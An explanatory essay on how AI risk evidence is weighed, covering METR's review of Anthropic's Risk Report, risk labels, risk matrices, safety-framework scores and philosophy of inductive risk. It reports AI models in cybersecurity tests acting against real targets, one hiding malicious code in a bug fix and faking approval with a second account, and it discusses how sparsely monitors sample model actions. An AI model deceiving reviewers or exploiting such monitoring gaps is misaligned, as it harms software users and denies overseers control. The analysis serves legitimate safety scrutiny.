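METR wrote two versions of its review. The original covers the Risk Report as Anthropic first published it. The updated version accounts for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, and the scores above come from that version. METR (2026) recommends the original to readers.

The main difference concerns one of the five people in the follow-up, who never directly answered whether the model fell below the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR's more accurate summary is that, after follow-up, 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one did not answer directly. In the original, METR called the miscount a significant issue with the adequacy of information. It also noted that Anthropic had dropped the word "modest" from the survey's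 description of the scaffolding improvements, which slightly overstated the result.

METR removed both complaints from the updated version, and the score for information rose to "sufficient". The correction did not improve the rigor score, because the same 16 people had still answered the same coarse question. METR could call the information sufficient because Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, and still call the evidence inadequate in the same review because it was too weak.

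Anthropic could veto publication of the review. METR describes this as a feature of a pilot process and wants future agreements to limit developers to redacting sensitive material. Anthropic made no redactions, and the published review was critical. METR was also free throughout to tell the public that a review was under way, so a veto would probably have attracted attention. The arrangement is more troubling over a series of reviews, because readers can learn only from the ones the developer allows to be published.

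### A true conclusion with weak support

A conclusion can be true of a model even if the evidence doesn't support it, because support depends on how different the evidence would have looked if the conclusion were false. Statisticians express this as a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true divided by its probability if a rival conclusion is true. A ratio near 1 means the evidence barely helps to choose between the two conclusions.

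Suppose one version of the invented hospital's assistant makes a serious error in one draft in 10,000 and another makes one in 200. The better version would pass five demonstrations 99.95% of the time and the worse one 97.5% of the time, a ratio of 1.02. They would pass 600 test cases 94% and 5% of the time, a ratio of 19. If the hospital has the better version and its board approves it after watching only the demonstrations, the board's conclusion is true, but it would almost certainly have approved the worse one too.

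Nobody can calculate such a ratio for the Anthropic survey, but METR's statement that the results provide "little evidence about the level of overall risk" implies that the ratio is not far from 1. Sixteen people could have given the same answers about a model with a 30% chance of crossing the threshold within three months.

The survey's design matters even if Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6, partly because developers reuse their methods, and a survey that produces a reassuring result for a safe model may produce the same result for a dangerous one. METR suggested adding an answer option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage, along with using neutral wording and a larger sample. It also suggested tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently developers turn computing power into better models.

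The second reason is timing. Months of uneventful public use helped to persuade METR, but Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model, because a developer can collect it only by taking the risk being assessed. Treating the absence of reports as evidence also assumes that someone who saw the model automating a scientific field would recognise this and make it public. That seems reasonable for a widely used commercial model, but less so for one that a company uses only in its own laboratories.

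### Anthropic's findings since August

Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August 2026, used a different threshold, because Anthropic had rewritten its policy and no longer measured models against an entry-level researcher. *Autonomy Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes the new threshold. A model crosses it by substituting for an entire set of research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or by dramatically accelerating AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

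Anthropic found in August that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though it believed the research was not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports both this finding and the company's statement that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software. The two claims are compatible. If writing code took half of a researcher's time and AI reduced that to nothing, the research would go only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before.

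Estimating progress from productivity requires a further inference. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, Anthropic holds that even a roughly fourfold gain in individual productivity would not double the pace of progress, because of diminishing returns. If the pace of progress grew with the square root of effort, four times the effort would exactly double it, so Anthropic must be assuming that returns diminish somewhat faster than that. In the Opus 4.6 survey, staff estimated their own productivity gains at 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Whether gains like these are alarming depends heavily on how productivity is assumed to convert into progress.

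"Not twice as fast" shares some of the weakness of "under 50%", since it covers speed-ups of both 10% and 90%. And nobody can observe how fast Anthropic's research would have gone without AI. *AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's own figures show its models' capabilities growing faster than linearly, although short of the doubling in its policy. Readers who care about acceleration below that level will learn more from the figures than from the finding.

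A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the rating for automated research is "low" but held with noticeably less conviction than before, because Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated. The evidence was also ageing when it appeared, since Anthropic's report covers events only up to 15 July (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Thezvi adds that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, could have requested an external review but had not.

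In a later system card for two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes external testing by METR as "consistent with" its own assessment. It also repeats that it now rates the risk from misaligned models as low instead of very low. Consistency is a modest standard, since one test result can be consistent with very different levels of risk.

### What a trial of novices permits

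A randomized trial needs fewer assumptions than an opinion survey because researchers compare what people do with and without AI. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a trial testing whether AI models help novices with biology laboratory work, which matters for estimating how far AI could help an untrained person cause harm. Some of the 153 participants could use AI, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

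Those percentages are 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 by a standard approximation. The main result is therefore compatible with AI help cutting the success rate to about a fifth or nearly tripling it.

In a later analysis of pooled data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is in the opposite direction from the main result, but the two are compatible because they measure different things and both intervals include 1, the value for no effect. Someone could accurately quote the 5.2% and 6.6% to reassure the public, or the 1.4 to alarm it, but either use would claim more than the trial shows.

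The trial supports one fairly firm finding, that few novices using the AI models of mid-2025 completed all of the core work in these conditions. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, so the 95% interval for the success rate extends only to about 13%. A prediction that those models would make most novices competent at this work was therefore wrong.

The result does not support a finding that AI makes no difference. If AI help had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect more often than not. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would have required about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as the trial had. Success was so rare that, with 153 participants, the researchers had only nine successes to compare.

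A trial's relevance to risk depends on what researchers choose to measure. In one Anthropic trial, participants spent two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. Anthropic reports average scores of 63% with Claude Opus 4 and 25% with the internet alone, though every participant made critical errors. To draw a conclusion about real danger from these scores, a reviewer has to assume that a better plan on paper leads to more success in practice. Anthropic says it is not sure how such gains translate into the real world, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model. Hong and colleagues observed practical work, so their trial relies much less on this assumption.

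Even a comparison between two models can mislead if the test conditions differ. In another written exercise, experts who had three days with Opus 4.6 scored 0.52 on average, while experts who had four days with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, scored 0.61. Anthropic described the newer model as slightly less helpful, but acknowledged that the difference in time may explain some of the gap.

The novice trial has a similar limit, because Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025. Anyone who cites their result as evidence about a 2026 model must also assume that the newer model helps novices no more than the older ones did. That assumption would be hard to defend for a model that performs much better on other biology tests.

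## Risk ratings and readiness scores

In the invented hospital, the upper bound on serious errors reaching patients is 0.05% if pharmacists catch 90% of them, or 0.25% if they catch 50%. To call the risk "low", a reviewer needs a *cut-off*, the point on a scale where one label ends and the next begins. Suppose the hospital has set "low" at under 0.1%, or fewer than 40 patients a year. With the same test results, the risk is then "low" at the 90% catch rate but not at the 50% rate.

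The label changes at a catch rate of 80%, because 0.5% × (1 − 0.80) = 0.1%. Catching 45 of 50 planted errors would not settle whether the true rate is that high, because the 95% interval starts at about 78%. So the hospital also has to decide whether its cut-off applies to the best estimate or to the pessimistic end of the interval.

The same choice comes up with the assistant's error rate, since 0.5% is an upper bound. A reviewer who began by treating every error rate as equally likely would expect 66 serious errors a year in the drafts. If pharmacists caught half of those, 33 would reach patients, which is about 0.08% and therefore "low". Two reviewers could agree about the tests and the pharmacists and still report different labels, and a board member who saw only the word "low" could not tell which method produced it. The reviewer can fix this in one line, for example "low: upper bound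 0.05%, cut-off 0.1%, assuming pharmacists catch 90%".

### Risk matrices

Many organisations rate each risk for likelihood and severity, then look up the combination in a grid called a risk matrix. Each cell has either a colour or a score, and the score is often the product of the two ratings. Whoever designs the matrix chooses the cut-offs and the rule for combining the ratings, and so decides how much weight severity gets relative to likelihood.

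The best-known criticism is Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. A matrix can put very different risks in the same cell and rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

The invented hospital could easily make the second mistake. Suppose it scores likelihood as 1 if an error affects under 0.1% of patients, 2 if it affects 0.1% to 1%, and 3 if it affects more. It scores severity by the extra days an affected patient spends in hospital, with 1 for less than a day, 2 for one to ten days, and 3 for more. It then multiplies the two scores.

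| | Missing blood thinner | Doubled laxative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients affected a year | 36 (0.09%) | 50 (0.125%) |
| Likelihood score | 1 | 2 |
| Extra hospital days per affected patient | 9 | 1.2 |
| Severity score | 2 | 2 |
| Matrix score | 2 | 4 |
| Extra hospital days a year | 324 | 60 |

Someone working from the matrix scores would deal with the laxative first, although the missing blood thinner leads to more than five times as many hospital days. Nine days and 1.2 days fall in the same severity band, so the scores don't reflect that difference. The much smaller difference between 0.09% and 0.125% doubles the score because a cut-off happens to fall between them. Narrower bands would make such mistakes smaller but wouldn't eliminate them.

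Cox's harshest conclusion is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" for sets of risks in which the frequent harms are mild and the severe ones rare, a common pattern in practice. Suppose, for example, that likelihood and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, that 0.5 or above counts as "high", and that the two scores always add up to 0.75. A risk that scores 0.375 on both scales is "low" on both and gets the bottom rating, and its size, likelihood times severity, is 0.14. A risk with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 gets a higher rating because its likelihood is "high", but its size is only 0.035. Every risk in this set with the higher rating is smaller than every risk with the lower one, so the hospital would do better to set priorities at random than to follow the ratings.

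People who use matrices can reply that they want a screening tool that separates the plainly large risks from the plainly small ones and gets pharmacists and engineers discussing the same list. Cox's paper allows for this use. He proposed as a minimum requirement that no risk in the top category should be smaller than any risk in the bottom one, and a designer can meet it by leaving a wide middle category between them. The matrix then cannot rank the risks in the middle, so the hospital has to go back to estimates like those in the last row of the table. Those estimates would let it rank the risks without a matrix, and if it doesn't have them, its scores of 1 and 2 were guesses.

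### Readiness levels

Engineers often rate a technology's maturity using *technology readiness levels*, a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA developed for space hardware. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. At level 4, components work in a laboratory, and at level 6, a prototype has worked in a relevant environment. Level 7 requires a demonstration in the operational environment, and level 9 requires success in actual operation.

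A reviewer might rate the hypothetical hospital's assistant at level 6 based on its 600 test cases, but only if the reviewer accepts written cases as a "relevant environment". A stricter reviewer might rate it at level 4. The scale measures where a technology has been shown to work but not how often it fails there, so an assistant that makes a serious error in one draft in 200 and another that makes one in 10,000 could both be at level 6.

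Readiness levels are *ordinal*, meaning they give an order but no distances. Level 6 is above level 5, but getting from 5 to 6 may take many times as much work as getting from 2 to 3. Averaging the levels treats all the steps as equal. Suppose one product has two parts at level 5, and a rival has one part at level 2 and another at level 9. The averages are 5 and 5.5, so the rival looks more mature. But if each level is replaced with the share of development work completed, say 5% at level 2, 60% at level 5 and 100% at level 9, the averages become 60% and 52.5%. The rival is now behind, even though only the spacing of the levels has changed and their order is the same.

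Reporting the lowest level avoids the problem, because a part at level 2 is still the least mature whatever numbers are assigned to the levels. It also suits a system that needs all its parts to work. If the assistant writes excellent prose but nobody has tested its connection to the hospital's medication records, the quality of the prose can't make up for the untested connection.

The scores in a risk matrix are ordinal too. In the hospital example, multiplying them gave 2 and 4, which a manager might take to mean that the laxative was twice as serious.

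### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

The hypothetical hospital has a number for "low", but Anthropic's risk ratings may not be so strictly defined. In August 2026, the company raised its rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low". The rating covers the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation deliberately does serious harm there, such as by sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. The blogger thezvi, who went through the report claim by claim, doubts that any strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium", and calls the conclusion "kind of vibey".

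Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* identifies one set of tests as the main cause. Between 25 and 28 July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a single challenge 122 times with several models, giving them internet access and removing safeguards. AISI counted 19 actions against real targets on the live internet, spread across ten runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious, an agent offered a public software project a bug fix with malicious code hidden inside, then used a second account to make it look as though someone had approved the fix.

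These tests fell outside the period the report covers, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the report. It also maintained that its arguments "likely still support" the old label. The ten runs in which models acted against real targets are certainly evidence, so The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws too sharp a contrast when it concludes that the company raised the rating to reflect uncertainty and not new evidence. But Anthropic didn't yet know why the models had behaved this way, or whether they would do so inside the company with the usual safeguards on.

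The security commentary treats the new label as a precaution that Anthropic's formal reasoning did not require. But doubt about an argument can raise the risk even if the argument is probably right. Take some invented numbers. Let "very low" mean a risk under 1 in 10,000, and suppose Anthropic's arguments imply 1 in 20,000. If there is a 10% chance that the arguments are wrong, and the risk in that case is 1 in 500, the overall risk is

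0.9 × 1/20,000 + 0.1 × 1/500 ≈ 1/4,000

This is above the cut-off for "very low", although the arguments are 90% likely to be correct. Someone in this position could sensibly say that the arguments support one label and then choose a higher one. Thezvi reasons similarly. He thinks uncertainty alone would justify "low" even for a reader broadly persuaded by Anthropic's claims, and he leans towards "medium" because he is not persuaded by several of them.

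A reader who sees only the label cannot distinguish this situation from one in which Anthropic had found its models to be more dangerous. Axios' headline, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), suggests that the models are more dangerous. The difference matters because unread transcripts should be read, whereas more dangerous models need stronger safeguards.

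### Adding and multiplying words

Anthropic's report also has a formula for combining its smaller judgments. For each type of misalignment, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The formula is sound, but most of its inputs are expressed in words rather than numbers. For example, the report describes catastrophic harm from known misalignment as "likely to be mitigated". If "likely" means that safeguards would prevent 60% of the harm, 40% remains. If it means 95%, 5% remains, and the product is one-eighth as large.

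Part of the case for "likely" is that a harmful model would have to act many times and monitoring would catch it at least once. But according to the security commentary, one Anthropic monitor samples 25% of high-impact actions by the most common coding agents and only 0.2% of much of the other internal traffic in which models use tools. If a model acted ten times and the sampling were random, the chance that at least one action was sampled would be 94% in the first kind of traffic and 2% in the second. Other monitors and controls may close some of the gap, but of these two probabilities, only the 94% fits the word "likely".

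The report's overall risk is a sum, so it cannot be smaller than any of its parts. Thezvi points out that Anthropic rates the risk from *engineered* misalignment, which someone introduces on purpose, as "low". If "low" means the same thing there as in the overall rating, the arguments could never have supported an overall rating of "very low". If it is only an ordinary adjective there, the ratings are consistent. Without a definition, readers cannot tell which meaning is intended.

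The label has also not consistently matched Anthropic's assessment of the risk. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April, it kept the label "very low" for Claude Mythos Preview while saying that the risk was higher than before. In August, it changed the label although it thought its arguments probably still supported the old one. There was also an error in June, when the summary of a system card gave alignment risk as "low" but the body gave it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. A numerical estimate in both places would at least have given a proofreader something to check the label against.

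Anthropic also went back and changed its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", because a premise of the old rating had turned out to be false. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who rated the models' answers used them without the filters that block dangerous biology. About 50,000 people exchanged roughly 133 million messages with the models in that time, and the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic changed the rating even though it searched the transcripts it had kept and found no sign of worrying misuse. The misalignment rating moved between the same two labels because of a doubt that Anthropic had not yet resolved.

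Later events made that doubt look justified. Anthropic's case had relied partly on its alignment assessments, which test a model's behaviour and tendencies before release. In a later account of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", and said it had since added tests aimed at this behaviour. This weakens the claim that the arguments still supported "very low", though it doesn't prove that "low" was the right label in August.

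Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) followed in October with an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers with this access can check whether the reasoning is coherent, but they have to take the underlying evidence as Anthropic presents it.

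### Safety frameworks as percentages

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies and found that every one earned less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many of the thresholds relied on terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached.

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion.

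The study reports the ceiling for each of its four areas as well as overall, which makes it a useful example of what weights do.

| Area | Peer ceiling | Equal weights | Weights favouring analysis | Weights favouring governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk governance | 75% | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 25% | 20% | 30% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 25% | 40% | 10% |
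| Overall ceiling | | 54% | 48% | 60% |

Equal weights reproduce the published 54%. The other two sets of weights are invented, but both are defensible. Someone might give more weight to analysis because a company that cannot estimate its risks has little to govern, or to governance because good estimates are useless if nobody has the authority to act on them. Switching between these two sets of weights changes the overall figure by 12 percentage points, although the frameworks stay the same.

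Weights can also change which framework ranks first. Imagine one framework that scores 60% for governance and 20% in the other three areas, and another that scores 28% in all four. With equal weights, the first ranks higher, with 30% overall. If governance counts for a tenth of the total, the first gets 24% and ranks lower. A ranking that holds under any sensible set of weights is much more useful than one that depends on a particular set, and anyone with the scores for each area can check whether a ranking does.

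A weighted average also lets strength in one area offset a weakness in another. If the invented hospital gave equal weight to readability, staff training, data protection and freedom from serious errors, an assistant with full marks for the first three and none for the last would score 75%. Requiring a minimum score in each area would prevent this, just as rating a system by its least ready component prevents the other components from masking an untested one.

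Raters have to award marks before anyone can weight them, and Stelling and colleagues list subjective judgment among the limitations of their scoring. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they publish the mark, supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements, so a second rater can mark the same text and compare the results.

Such a comparison needs care because low marks are so common in this study. More than half of the companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Suppose two raters each give zero on 80% of criteria and some credit on the remaining 20%. Even if they marked at random, they would agree 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If they actually agreed on 80% of criteria, they would have covered only (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 38%, of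 the distance from chance to perfect agreement, a measure called Cohen's kappa. If the raters agreed no better than that, a difference of two or three percentage points between companies would mean little.

### What scores are good for

Scores still have uses. With a fixed list of criteria, someone comparing twelve long policy documents is less likely to excuse in one company what they would count against another. Psychologists have repeatedly found that simple formulas match or beat expert judgment at many kinds of prediction, partly because people are inconsistent. The breakdown by area also provides information that a general impression could not. Stelling and colleagues found that the gap between the median company and the peer ceiling was widest in governance (20% against 75%), which suggests that most companies could improve a good deal by copying arrangements that a competitor has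 already written down.

Scores also help people track changes. Stelling and colleagues report that some companies weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks, without a clear justification. A lower score on the same criterion makes such a change easy to spot, provided that the criteria, weights and marking standard have stayed the same. If the marking scheme changes, someone has to mark the old frameworks again under the new scheme before comparing the two years' scores. Anthropic would need to do the same with its labels. If it published cut-offs for "very low" and "low" and applied them to its earlier reports, readers could see how much of the change in labels since February came from the models.

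How far a score can be trusted also depends on what the raters assessed. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was, and they warn that companies may not do what their documents promise. A company's score of 34% therefore applies only to its document. The invented hospital might reasonably use the score to decide which supplier to question more closely about its procedures, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a rating of the assistant on the ward.

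## Acceptable risk, the cost of error and the burden of proof

The invented hospital calls a risk "low" if serious errors reach fewer than 0.1% of patients. Testing can't set that threshold, because it depends on how bad it is for a patient to go home with the wrong dose and how much the hospital gains from the assistant. The board has to weigh both before it releases the assistant, but philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether evaluators also have to weigh them before the board sees any results.

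### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they do. His argument runs as follows:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
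5. So scientists make value judgments as part of doing science.

We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner set aside the more familiar point that scientists have biases and choose their topics for moral reasons, because his opponents could answer that these biases and choices come before the science or interfere with it. They could not as easily say this about deciding when the evidence is sufficient.

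The hospital's evaluators made such a decision when they reported a 95% upper bound, because the same 600 clean cases give a different bound at each confidence level.

| Confidence level | Upper bound on serious errors in drafts | Errors a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.38% | about 153 |
| 95% | 0.50% | about 200 |
| 99% | 0.76% | about 306 |

Evaluators who choose a 95% confidence level out of habit accept up to a one-in-twenty chance that their method will understate the error rate. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the customary levels.

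An AI evaluator can easily follow Rudner's practical advice, which was to be precise about the value judgments in an inquiry instead of making them unconsciously. Matching the standard of evidence to the seriousness of a mistake is harder, because the evaluator has to know how serious a mistake would be. The hospital's evaluators can ask a pharmacist, but evaluators at the company that built the underlying model may not know that a hospital will use it.

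### Jeffrey's reply

*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) uses this difficulty to argue against Rudner's first premise. If a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus, the evidence might be strong enough to justify giving the vaccine to pet monkeys but not to children. The hypothesis that the batch is free from virus does not specify who will receive it, so a scientist who accepts or rejects it once for everyone will apply the wrong standard to some decisions. Always using the strictest standard would not help, because it would be too strict for every less serious use.

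Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, so that a doctor and a vet, for example, can each apply their own values. This approach suits general-purpose AI models well, since the same model might draft hospital discharge instructions in one deployment and birthday messages in another.

To follow Jeffrey, though, an evaluator needs the probability that the error rate is below the bound. A 95% upper bound does not provide that probability, because calculating it requires a prior. If the hospital's evaluators treat every error rate as equally likely beforehand, there is a 95% chance that the assistant's rate is below 0.5%. With the Jeffreys prior (named after a different person), the chance is almost 99%. For a claim such as "this model could carry out a kind of cyberattack that nobody has seen before", evaluators have nothing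 close to 600 comparable cases, and any probability would be mostly opinion. Jeffrey listed the lack of a satisfactory theory of probability among the difficulties with his view.

Rudner had already answered the proposal in 1953. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that 95% is the right figure, and so has judged the evidence for it good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses of any kind, including those about probabilities. But he called Rudner's objection one of the most serious and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to his own theory.

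Rudner's answer seems right, but it matters less in some cases than in others. The hospital's evaluators must choose between 95% and 99%, or report both. From either figure, the board can learn that the assistant might be worse than the bound, which it could not learn from a verdict of "safe". An evaluator who reports probabilities therefore makes a smaller value judgment than Rudner's scientist did.

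Evaluators also can't always choose the form of their report. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that Rudner's conclusion still holds for people who advise policymakers, partly because of the form in which they must communicate. If a company's policy requires evaluators to report only whether a model is above or below a threshold, an evaluator who thinks there is a 30% chance that it is above still has to choose one.

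### Choices that never reach the decision-maker

*Inductive risk* is the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. The philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) argues that scientists take such risks long before they reach a conclusion.

Her main case is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and then looked for liver tumours. A pathologist re-examined the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so for the paper industry in 1990. The three readings produced different tumour counts. The seven pathologists could not agree, so they voted and counted four votes out of seven as a consensus.

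If a pathologist calls every borderline growth harmless, dioxin will tend to look safer than it is, which may lead to decisions that harm public health. Calling them all malignant will tend to exaggerate the danger, and industry may have to pay for needless regulation. Hiding the doses from the pathologists could not fully solve this, because the higher doses visibly damaged the liver, which could reveal the dose.

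Interpreting the counts required another judgment, about whether dioxin had a safe threshold. With only 50 rats at each dose, the study could not have detected a one-percentage-point rise in cancer, so the lack of a clear effect at the lowest dose did not prove that dose safe. According to Douglas, countries that assumed a safe threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the US.

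The hospital's evaluators could easily face the same problem. If they found four borderline drafts among the 600, including one with a sleeping tablet in the morning column, and marked all four as minor, they would report no serious errors and an upper bound of 0.5%. If they marked all four as serious, the bound would be about 1.5%, or roughly 600 errors a year. A board that receives only the first result cannot apply its own values to the four drafts, because it does not know they exist. The evaluators have already made part of the board's decision, so Jeffrey's division of labour fails here.

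Evaluators cannot avoid choices like this, but Douglas' conclusion is uncomfortable when they work for the company that wants to release the product. That company bears much of the harm from a false alarm, while other people may bear most of the harm from a missed danger. Douglas holds that wanting a claim to be true is never evidence for it, and that values should affect only how scientists deal with possible errors. But an outsider who sees only the final count cannot tell whether it reflects careful weighing of errors or wishful thinking. The hospital's evaluators can solve most of this problem by reporting both bounds and attaching the four drafts.

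### Betz and the hedged report

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) supports solutions such as reporting both bounds. Betz wants to keep moral and political values out of scientific findings because, in a democracy, legitimate institutions should set collective goals, not experts. He accepts that scientists who must give plain answers under uncertainty cannot avoid value judgments, but denies that they have to give plain answers. They can report a range, repeat the analysis with different assumptions, or say that something is possible and they have not been able to rule it out.

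Betz's example is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its authors. The guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and recommends a suitable kind of statement for each. For instance, authors who know only the direction of a change should not put a number on it.

Douglas objected that scientists must still decide whether their account of the uncertainty is accurate enough, and that this is a moral judgment too. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as "coal burns" or "plutonium is toxic". Some doubt always remains, but nobody needs to weigh the consequences of being wrong about whether coal burns. He admits that scientists may lack the time or resources to identify every uncertainty. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*,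 a reply to Betz, argues that the climate panel does not avoid the need to "translate" claims.

AI evaluators can follow Betz further than they can follow Jeffrey, because hedging does not require a probability. But a claim can be hedged until it is almost useless. After five successful demonstrations, an evaluator could truthfully tell the hospital's board that the assistant's rate of serious errors might be as high as 45%. The board would learn little except that it needs more evidence. To decide how much to hedge, the evaluator has to consider what the board needs and weigh the risk of being wrong against the risk of being unhelpful. Even if the evaluator hedges well, the board still has to decide what to do.

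### The simplest decision rule

Let B be the benefit of using the assistant for one discharge, p the probability that a serious error reaches the patient, and L the loss if that happens, measured in the same units as B. If the hospital gets the benefit either way, the expected gain from each discharge is

B − p × L

Not using the assistant gains nothing, so the hospital should deploy it if p × L is less than B. The highest acceptable probability is therefore B/L.

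This is a version of what Jeffrey calls the Bayes criterion, which is to choose the option with the greater expected value. His example is whether to skate on a frozen lake. The skater gets the benefit only if the ice holds, so the condition becomes (1 − p) × B > p × L, and the highest acceptable probability is B/(B + L). If the benefit of skating equals the loss from falling in, the skater should go as long as the chance of falling in is below one half. When L is much larger than B, as it is for the hospital, this formula and the earlier one give almost the same answer.

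Set B at 1. The upper bound on p is 0.05% if pharmacists catch 90% of the assistant's serious errors.

| Loss from one serious error (L) | p × L | Highest acceptable p (B/L) | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.1% | Release |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.05% | Break-even |
| 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.02% | Hold back |

An L of 1,000 means that one serious error would cancel the benefit of 1,000 discharges. Two board members could agree on every test result and still vote differently because one puts L at 1,000 and the other at 5,000. If the board releases the assistant whenever the risk is "low", with a cut-off of 0.1%, it implicitly sets L at 1,000, even if nobody on the board has discussed that number.

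The evaluators can leave the choice of L to the board. They can report that, at the upper bound, release is worthwhile if the board judges the harm of one serious error to be less than 2,000 times the benefit of one discharge. Betz recommends hedged statements of this kind, and the board can use this one directly.

Using an upper bound for p is a cautious choice, because the Bayes criterion uses the expected value. If the drafts contain 66 serious errors a year, as estimated earlier, and pharmacists catch 90% of them, p is about 0.017%. Multiplying this by an L of 5,000 gives 0.83, which is less than 1, so the rule permits the release that it forbade at the upper bound. The board may still prefer the upper bound, but it should know that exaggerating L as well, to be safe, would count the same worry twice.

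Under a more extreme rule, minimax, people choose the option whose worst case is least bad. If the hospital looked only at the worst outcome for one patient, it would reject the assistant at any value of p above zero. Jeffrey thought that always following minimax was needlessly cautious, but he accepted that it might sometimes be right and said there was no good account of when.

The decision rule is hardest to use when the possible loss is largest. If a loss is a million times the benefit, the highest acceptable probability is one in a million, and evaluators would need about three million independent cases without a failure to show that the risk was below that level. For some of the harms that worry AI developers, nobody knows what a representative case would be. Developers then need a rule for acting without a good estimate of the probability of harm.

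### Who has to prove what

The *burden of proof* determines which side must make its case, and so what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. It is separate from the standard of proof, which is how strong the case has to be. In the hours before the Challenger launch in 1986, for instance, the shuttle's engineers had to prove that it was unsafe to fly.

Suppose the hospital's board sets L at 5,000, so that the highest acceptable rate is 0.02% of patients, or 0.2% of drafts if pharmacists catch 90% of the errors. To show with 95% confidence that the assistant is below this limit, the evaluators would need about 1,500 cases with no serious errors, but they have only 600 cases. To show with the same confidence that it is above the limit, they would need at least four serious errors in those 600, since an assistant exactly at the limit would make four or more only about 3% of the time. With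 three or fewer errors, they could not show either.

The burden of proof decides the outcome over a wide range of results. If supporters have to prove that the assistant is safe enough, the hospital holds it back even after 600 cases without a serious error, whereas if critics have to prove that it is too dangerous, the hospital releases it even after three serious errors. Three errors in 600 cases would suggest a rate of 0.5% in the drafts, two and a half times the limit. A board that has not assigned the burden of proof will probably do so by accident, depending on who attends the meeting.

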